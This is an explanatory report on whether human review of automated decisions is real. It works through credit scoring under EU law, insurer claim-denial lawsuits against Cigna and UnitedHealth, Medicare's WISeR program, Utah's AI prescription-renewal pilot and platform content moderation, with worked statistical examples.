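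Many women are also reluctant. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* cites a survey in which Dutch women did not support AI reading scans without a radiologist. In another survey it cites, British women preferred AI as a reading aid or a replacement for one reader over AI that sorts scans.

De Vries and colleagues simulated an arrangement that would meet part of this concern. One radiologist reads every scan, and the model replaces the second reader only when it and the radiologist agree that the woman need not come back. In the simulation, this cut the workload by 37% and recalls by 12%, and still detected every cancer that routine double reading had found. The radiologists had read those scans without knowing that a model might be their only backup, so the simulation cannot show whether knowing this would have made them less careful.

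## Insurance and credit: when a recommendation is in effect the decision

Radiologists in Sweden's MASAI trial recalled fewer than four in ten of the women the model rated most at risk. German banks, by contrast, rarely went against a low credit score, and this led the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) to its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). OQ, who brought the case, had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her.

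SCHUFA gives lenders a score that predicts how likely a person is to repay. OQ asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only passed information to lenders and that they made the decisions, which would make its model an advisor.

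### How a score became a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, so the dispute was about whether a score could be a decision with such effects.

The CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumers whose scores were too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the CJEU's conclusion rests on this factual finding. If banks often lent to people with low scores, it would be much harder to call the same score a decision. A company that sells a model therefore can't make it an advisor by describing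 it as one. The model's role depends partly on how customers use the score, and they can start following it more closely without telling the seller.

The CJEU was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff followed the scores almost every time. The judgment sets no threshold for how often a lender would have to depart from a score before the score counted as mere advice. It also concerned an outside agency, and the gap is smaller for a bank that builds its own model, since that bank has the information OQ wanted. Even so, the GDPR itself gives the automatic refusal of an online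 credit application as an example of an automated decision.

The finding about German banks covered refusals only, and an average over all applicants can hide a bank's deference to low scores. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 98 of those 100, and also refuses 200 of the other 900 for its own reasons. It has followed the score in 798 of the 1,000 cases, so it seems to use its own judgment about a fifth of the time. But only 2% of the applicants with low scores get a loan, so for them the model is very nearly the final decider. To find out whether a model is an advisor, a designer should measure separately how often people follow its recommendations to refuse and its recommendations to approve.

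### What EU law requires now

The CJEU describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. A company may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved. A model can therefore lawfully make the final decision on a loan, with a person stepping in only if the applicant asks.

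In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that this would abandon the general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar objection. An early draft from the member governments dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

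The governments agreed on their final negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can begin only when Parliament has its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to have one in February. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

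Lenders don't have to comply with these duties yet. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this group of systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported that the amending law was in force by July 29.

Neither article includes a way to measure whether the oversight works. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since warnings about AI errors had only a limited effect in experiments.

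### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-known US dispute over nominal human review concerns a system that probably contains no learned model. The health insurer Cigna uses PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether a claim for a test or treatment meets its requirements. Doctors then sign off on the denials.

Healthcare Dive reports that a 2023 lawsuit accuses Cigna of rejecting more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The suit followed an investigation by ProPublica, which reported that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening the patient's file. One doctor denied as many as 60,000 a month, according to Courthouse News.

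At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. The 1.2 seconds is an average, and doctors probably signed large batches at once rather than looking at each claim for that long.

Cigna replies that PxDx is "a simple process" that speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and that no AI or algorithm powers it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Cigna (2025) again denied in its court filing that PxDx is an "algorithm." Computer scientists would call any matching procedure an algorithm, but Cigna may well be right that PxDx is not AI.

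That doesn't answer the complaint that California law requires Cigna to review each case individually and that Cigna did not do so. The doctor's signature adds nothing when a fixed rule can settle the claim correctly, but the doctor has to read about the patient's circumstances when they could change the answer.

The court has not decided which of these is true. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the suit continue but dismissed the claims for denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts. The judge also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their cases. At this stage a judge considers only whether a claim is plausible.

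### UnitedHealth's forecasts of recovery time

UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. The company has used it in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide government-funded benefits to older Americans. Families of two patients who had died sued the company in 2023, alleging that it used the forecasts to cut off care patients still needed.

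UnitedHealth has said the tool is only a guide. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that the news outlet STAT found internal documents in which managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the lawsuit, citing STAT, also claims that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecasts. No court has yet tested these allegations.

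A goal like that would leave little room for judgment. Suppose an employee handles 100 patients, each with a forecast of 20 days. If the goal applies to the total, the employee can grant 20 extra days, which a single patient who takes twice as long as forecast to recover would use up. If it applies to each patient, the employee can add less than five hours per patient.

The complaint also alleges that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against these denials, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The first figure covers only denials that were appealed, so it isn't the tool's error rate, though some accounts treat it as one. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably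 more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials in general, but many people who have just left the hospital are too ill to appeal.

A Senate investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. According to NFP, an insurance broker, a Senate report found that AI-based claims software contributed to a surge in such denials at the largest insurers. It is hard to say how much nH Predict contributed, partly because insurers had relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic.

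In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. Both claims depend on what UnitedHealth promised its members, including that physicians and clinical staff would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the company used nH Predict to deny claims. On that theory, even members who never had a claim denied could have lost money.

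The plaintiffs are only now getting the evidence that would settle how much the tool decided. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over all or some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The case was still open in September, when UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

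### Software may approve, but only a clinician may refuse

California has responded to such cases by treating approvals and refusals differently. Under SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, state-regulated health insurers may not let software deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that judgment, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history. The law contains no similar ban on approvals by software, so insurers can automate them.

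The model is then a filter whose approvals are final. If the software flags 20% of the requests for necessary care and the clinician wrongly upholds 10% of those flags, the insurer refuses 2% of necessary care. If the clinician upholds every flag, the insurer refuses 20%, as it would without a clinician. The review therefore protects patients only if the clinician is willing to disagree with the software.

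Insurers pay for some treatment that patients don't need, because nobody checks what the software approves. Medical practices can also learn which diagnoses get a claim approved. If the software matches diagnoses against a list, a dishonest practice only has to enter a listed diagnosis. Unchecked approval may still be reasonable for a cheap test, because it spares patients wrongful refusals. It makes less sense for expensive treatments that attract fraud, which are the main targets of a new federal program.

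CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began the program, called WISeR, in January 2026 and plans to run it for six years. In six states, companies use AI and other technology to review requests for services that CMS considers prone to fraud, waste or low value. These include skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee surgery, according to RISE's *New report*. Providers can skip the advance request, but a contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. Kaizen Automation, a software vendor, describes a rule on refusals similar to California's, under which AI can't refuse a request by itself and a licensed clinician with relevant expertise must review and make any refusal.

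That clinician works for a company that earns more when Medicare spends less. The contractor receives a percentage of the savings (DLA Piper, 2026), and under CMS's payment rules, it may also receive a payment for each pre-payment review that ends in a denied claim. CMS believes this does not encourage refusals, because it adjusts payments for quality, monitors denials and can cut a contractor's payments or remove it from the program.

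Whether such penalties are enough depends on how often CMS catches a wrongful refusal. Suppose a contractor earns $100 from each refusal and CMS detects 5% of the wrongful ones. The contractor loses money on wrongful refusals, on average, only if the penalty is above $100 ÷ 0.05, or $2,000.

Early figures from Texas suggest that physicians there do disagree with the first result. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests received approval at first, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the others. Out of every 100 requests, 38 went to a physician, who approved 22 of them. This is an override rate of about 58%, although some providers may have supplied missing documents in the meantime. More than one request in five was approved only after waiting for a second review.

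Hospitals have told Congress that patients are waiting longer for care, according to BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*. Hospitals earn money from treatments, so they have a reason to dislike the program, but CMS could settle whether waits have grown by publishing its records. In a June letter, the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) asks for the distribution of decision times, the appeal rate, and the number of requests that contractors approve, refuse or dismiss. Dismissals are worth counting separately because a patient whose request is dismissed has no approval but would be missing from a table of refusals.

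The savings may be modest at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the services covered, and that higher prices drive much of the growth. Deciding more accurately who needs a skin substitute would not lower its price. The program may also end before its six years are up, since Georgetown CHIR reports that it faces possible repeal.

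### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, because they are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. By assuming that people can, the policies let agencies justify adopting flawed systems and then blame the employee at the end of the process when something goes wrong.

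The experiments in which doctors gave up correct answers because a computer disagreed support the first claim. But the claim is too broad if it means that review never works, since the physicians in Texas approved more than half of the requests that reached them.

The claim that oversight rules shield companies from blame is harder to test. The Cigna allegations fit Green's account well because, if they are true, the doctors' signatures made a bulk process look like individual medical judgment. The other two disputes suggest the opposite. UnitedHealth's promise that clinicians would decide gave its members a contract claim to pursue. SCHUFA argued that the lenders were the real decision-makers, and the CJEU rejected the argument. A promise of human review can protect a company, but it can also give people the company refuses grounds to sue.

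A defender of oversight rules could add that dropping them would not remove the flawed systems, and that insurers might issue the same denials without a doctor's signature. Green's answer is to make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and show by experiment that the planned oversight works, before the public can review the plan. His article is about government, but the requirement to test oversight would suit insurers too. Cigna could have tested cheaply whether its doctors ever noticed a wrong denial.

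### How to tell whether a review is real

Data protection authorities in the EU have said since 2018 that human involvement must be more than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An outsider can check some of this without watching the reviewer work.

The easiest thing to check is whether reviewers had enough time. This means multiplying the number of cases by the minutes a careful reading takes, then comparing the result with the hours reviewers worked. A shortfall is strong evidence that no real review took place, but sufficient hours are weaker evidence that one did, because a reviewer can look at a file for ten minutes and still defer to the score.

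Reviewers also need information that could give them a reason to disagree. A loan officer who sees only a SCHUFA score can't tell whether it is based on a mistake. An insurer's physician should have the patient's records and the treating doctor's reasons, preferably including facts that the model did not use.

Employees' authority over a decision depends on what happens to them when they disagree with the model. A manager who tells staff to use their judgment but also sets a target for agreement with the model takes most of that authority away. Investigators should therefore ask for performance targets, bonus rules and disciplinary records as well as the written policy.

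The override rate is the most tempting measure, but it is as hard to interpret here as it was for drug-order warnings. Let e be the share of the model's refusals that are wrong, r the chance that a reviewer reverses a wrong refusal, and s the chance that the reviewer reverses a correct one. The override rate is

e × r + (1 − e) × s.

Suppose reviewers override 2% of a model's refusals and never override a correct one. The model could be wrong in 2% of its refusals, with reviewers catching every error, or wrong in 40%, with reviewers catching one error in twenty. A low override rate therefore can't distinguish reviewers who catch every error from those who miss most of them. A high rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers who approve everything would produce a high rate too.

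An insurer can measure r directly by mixing old cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers reverse none of 30 refusals that the insurer knows to be wrong, r is almost certainly below 10%. The test should also include correct refusals, to measure s. The known errors should be about as rare as real ones, because if they are more common, the rare-target effect will make the reviewers look better than they are.

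## Prescription renewals in Utah: the model approves alone

Under a pilot program, Utah has agreed to let a model renew some prescriptions by itself, while physicians decide the requests it does not approve. The model belongs to Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. California similarly lets insurers' software approve care but not refuse it.

In the summer of 2026, about seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The model is an advisor until that changes.

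The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The 12-month agreement was due to end in October 2026, but the office could extend it once, by up to a year.

### From request to renewal

A patient first proves their identity, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name matches and looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

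The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and overdue lab tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, the model renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. It escalates complicated or contradictory cases to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

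The original list had 192 drugs, including inhalers, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It has no controlled substances, such as opioids.

Patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the chatbot turns them down, they can get a code for a free video visit, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic normally charges $39 for a visit, so it has a financial reason to approve renewals.

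### Why renewing is easier than prescribing

A clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug and dose. The patient has usually taken the drug for some time, so any allergy or serious side effect would probably have shown up by now. The model can't change the dose or start a new drug, and after a limited number of renewals the patient must see a clinician. If the model's confidence is low, it can escalate the case, which delays the renewal.

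The remaining task is to notice changes in a patient's health or circumstances. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told Perrone (2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*) that these have often changed after six months. The chatbot relies mostly on patients to report such changes. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient received, but it has no lab results or doctors' notes.

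The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that this information matters most for chronic illness, which the pilot treats, but argues that ordinary renewals often rely on no more information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. The comparison of available information is fair, but the office has no figures on how often those ordinary renewals harm patients.

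The office therefore recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video visit, but let them decline both. A strict requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot could help most, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

### Three stages of authority

| Phase | Renewals covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
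| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

At the start of phase 2, the model becomes a filter whose approvals are final. A physician who finds a mistake can still contact the patient, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

Other accounts of these stages differ from the agreement. Axios and Dinsmore report that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement sets 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase 2, which would mean about 100 patients instead of 1,000.

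Doctronic must send the state monthly reports on how many requests the model approved and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. The agreement sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase, but Utah's second renewal pilot, with a company called Legion, does. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's model on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second.

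### What 250 correct renewals would prove

Suppose physicians check n renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

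| Renewals checked, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 28 | about 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even after a perfect phase 1, the model could therefore still get 12 in every 1,000 renewals wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for an antacid but not for a blood thinner.

The first row shows why it matters whether the 250 cases are per class or in total. Doctronic's list has nine classes, so 250 patients spread evenly across them would give about 28 per class. Blood thinners and related drugs make up only 5 of the 192 drugs, so if patients were instead spread evenly across the drugs, six or seven would be taking one of these five. Seven correct renewals can't rule out an error rate of 35%. Checking 250 cases in every class would take about 2,250 cases and, if all were correct, would lower the bound on the error rate to 1.2% for each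 class.

The formula also assumes that the physicians catch every error. If they miss a share h, the bound rises to

3 ÷ (n × (1 − h)).

If a physician misses half the errors, the bound for phase 1 doubles to 2.4%. This is a realistic worry because doctors in experiments often accepted a computer's wrong advice.

Phase 3 gathers evidence slowly. To get 3,000 checked cases, the model would have to process 30,000 renewals at a 10% sampling rate, or 60,000 at 5%. The sampling is still worthwhile because, like random audits in fraud operations, it covers cases that nobody found suspicious.

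This evidence applies to the version of the model that the physicians checked. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The additional approvals would be for requests that the earlier version escalated, so the earlier approvals provide little evidence about them. The agreement doesn't require the count to restart after such a change.

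### Results of the first five months

Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the state's data for the first five months, which work out as follows per 1,000 requests.

| Model's output | Requests | What physicians concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first physician agreed on 655 and wanted more information on 65 |
| Escalate | 280 | Physicians agreed on 193 and found 87 overly cautious |

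The first physician thus agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two found approval appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals. But because the second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, this step could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also have a second physician review some of the renewals that the first had approved.

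When physicians withheld approval, they wanted information such as recent lab results, which the pharmacy database does not contain. Many of these disagreements may therefore come from missing records, and a better model would not fix them.

Both 91% and 97% fall short of the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, although Legion handles only psychiatric drugs. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number. If it was 250 requests, the model recommended about 180 renewals, about 5 of which neither physician approved. With so few cases, the true rate of such renewals could be as high as 6%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

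About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Physicians were approving every renewal, so these results are reassuring about the pilot so far but show little about what the model would do alone. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

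### The 99% accuracy claim

In January, a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. That figure comes from a study, described in the agreement, in which Doctronic's own staff compared the AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care video visits. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the top diagnoses in 81%.

The study tested the AI on urgent-care patients, who arrive with a new problem, whereas a renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient. Agreement on the plan is also a lenient test. In at least 18% of cases, the AI's plan matched the clinician's even though their diagnoses differed, perhaps because many minor illnesses get similar treatment. On real renewals, physicians agreed with the AI on first review in 91% of cases.

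### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only afterward. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported them.

The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was checking every renewal. The second point is a good defense of phase 1, but physicians stop checking every renewal once phase 2 begins. In Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle gave a similar answer and added that physicians would stay involved throughout.

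The American College of Physicians (ACP) made a more lasting objection, that agreement rates alone don't show the tool is safe to use independently. A physician who reads the chatbot's summary and agrees with it may be missing the same fact the chatbot missed. To find such errors, the state would have to follow patients after their renewals or compare the chatbot's information with full health records.

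Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI prescribing programs, told Perrone that economic interests and worries about jobs drive much of the opposition. Doctors do earn money from visits that a chatbot could replace, but the state still accepted some of their concerns about particular drugs.

In May, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three blood thinners, it proposed requiring questions about bleeding before every renewal, lab results on file and a physician visit at about 90 days. It also wanted lab results for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. These proposals seem inconsistent with the office's claim, in the same memo, that the list already excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring. According to Perrone, several drugs were off the list by July, including one for irregular heartbeats. The office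 has since set up a working group with the medical board.

### Patients who try to fool the model

Outside security researchers tested the system and found potential weaknesses when users try to manipulate it. The office replied that the safeguards greatly reduce the risk to typical users and that hard limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

The reply about typical users doesn't address the researchers' tests, which examined what hostile users could do. The hard limit, a fixed list of drugs, is a better answer because it still applies if someone manipulates the model into a bad decision, and it leaves out the drugs that people most want to misuse or resell.

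A patient doesn't need technical skill to get a renewal they shouldn't have. Someone who can't afford a doctor's visit might deny having side effects. Physicians who later review the case would see the same false answers, so reviewing a larger sample of cases would not help much. Lab results and health records would help more because the patient does not write them.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

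Utah's licensing division has agreed that, during the pilot, it will not penalize Doctronic for letting its AI authorize renewals. It also will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the clinician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. Once the model approves renewals alone, there may be no licensed person who faces discipline for a bad one.

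Injured patients can still sue because the agreement leaves their legal remedies intact. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, found it unclear about Doctronic's accountability for such injuries, according to TechTarget. Doctronic's terms of service also stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

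The office objected in May that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgment. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the liability cap for renewals in the pilot. If a company can limit its losses to $200 per claim, it has little financial reason to prevent a $100,000 injury.

Federal rules are also unsettled. Doctronic regards its AI as practicing medicine, which states regulate, but some experts told Perrone that the AI falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices. The company would not say whether it had sought the FDA's permission.

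A right to sue is of little use if the company can't pay damages. The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but does not require malpractice insurance. Appalach AI's unsigned blog post *Utah Lets AI Renew Prescriptions* reports that Doctronic carries coverage comparable to a physician's. The state could require such coverage before phase 2, when the company's physicians stop checking renewals in advance.

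## Content moderation: automatic removal, human review and appeal

Utah's pilot currently holds each prescription renewal until a physician approves it. Social networks, by contrast, usually publish a post within seconds and check afterward whether it breaks the rules. In effect, they grant every request and then look for approvals to revoke.

### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a video, the platform computes a digital fingerprint of the file and compares it with the fingerprints of material it has already banned, such as known images of child abuse. This check is a fixed rule that can't recognize new material, but a match can block the video before anyone sees it.

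A new video goes to a classifier, a learned model that estimates how likely the video is to break a particular rule. If the score is very high, the platform can remove the video automatically. If the score is middling, the platform can show the video to fewer people, queue it for human review, or do both. A video with a low score stays up, but users can still report it. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, human reviewers look at videos that users flag. If they find a violation, they remove or restrict the video, and its creator can usually appeal.

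Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company uses large language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts are harmless. No reviewer sees those posts, so the model's approval is final unless someone reports them again. The remaining queue contains a larger share of real violations, which should weaken the rare-target effect.

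### Removing, queuing or ranking lower

People can see a post while it waits for a moderator, so a platform that falls behind on reviews lets more content through. A similar backlog at a bank holds back more loan requests, because applicants get no loan until the bank decides.

The harm from a violating post depends on how many people see it before it is removed. Meta therefore tracks prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to violating content.

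Suppose users publish a million posts, 1,000 of which break the rules, and each post would get 1,000 views if left up. A model flags 900 of the violating posts and 1,000 legitimate ones. A reviewer decides on a post after half of its potential views would have occurred. As in the example at the start, reviewers approve 20% of the violating posts they see and block 5% of the legitimate ones.

| What happens to flagged posts | Views of violating posts | Views lost by legitimate posts | Posts people review |
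|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The platform removes them at once | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The platform hides them until a person decides | 190,000 | 525,000 | 1,900 |
| The platform cuts their reach by 80% | 280,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| They stay up until a person decides | 640,000 | 25,000 | 1,900 |

With the same model and reviewers, violating posts get more than three times as many views if flagged posts stay up during review as they do if the platform hides them, but hiding them makes legitimate posts lose 21 times as many views. If flagged posts stay up, faster review would cut views of violating posts from 640,000 to 352,000, assuming reviewers decided after a tenth of a post's views instead of half.

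In this example, reducing the reach of posts deprives legitimate ones of nearly as much value as removal would. Let p be the chance that a post breaks the rules, H the harm it would do at full reach if it does, and V the value of its views if it doesn't. Cutting its reach by a share c prevents expected harm of c × p × H and loses expected value of c × (1 − p) × V. Both grow in proportion to c, so if cutting reach is worthwhile at all, removing the post is better still. Choosing reduced reach over removal therefore requires a reason other than views, such as a penalty that removal can bring for the user. The platform may also only want to slow a post down until a person has read it.

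### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020 the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company let its automated systems remove videos without human review, knowing that some of those videos would be harmless. The alternative was to limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have left more violating videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube chose to accept lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

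The removal totals come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the appeal totals come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
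| Share of removals appealed | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Creators appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. The most likely explanation is that more of the removals were wrong, as YouTube had expected. The comparison is rough because the shift to automation began before the end of March, so the first-quarter baseline includes part of it, and Google revised how it counts appeals in June 2020. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for most videos removed without human review, which gave creators less reason to appeal.

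YouTube's normal workload shows why it had used human reviewers. Every quarter, they cleared "millions" of videos that the automated systems had flagged. If that means at least 2 million, and the systems had flagged all of the 5.6 million videos removed in the first quarter, then at least 26% of their flags were false alarms. That rate is acceptable when people review the flagged videos, but a platform that removes them all automatically will take down many harmless ones.

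As reviewers could return, YouTube assigned them to what it called the highest-impact areas. It did not call the experiment a failure, and for the most dangerous material it may well have been right to accept wrongful removals rather than miss harmful videos. The success rate of appeals doubled, but that doesn't show whether YouTube was right, because it doesn't measure how many harmful videos the broader automatic removal caught.

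### Meta demands more confidence

In January 2025, Meta went in the opposite direction, confining its automatic searches mainly to illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, it relied more on users to report a post before it acted. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's promise that the filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down. According to FIRE, a free-speech group, Meta also raised the confidence it required before reducing a post's reach. FIRE understood that every removal would need several human reviewers, but Meta's later report mentions multiple layers of review only "in some cases."

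The company estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 were wrong, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. It was removing millions of items a day that month, so the estimate implies at least 200,000 wrongful removals a day.

Meta reports that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. But a platform can make fewer mistakes by removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and those for bullying from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. At an unchanged error rate, 54% fewer removals for hateful conduct would also mean 54% fewer wrongful ones. Meta had also relaxed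 its rules on hate speech, so some posts that used to be violations no longer were.

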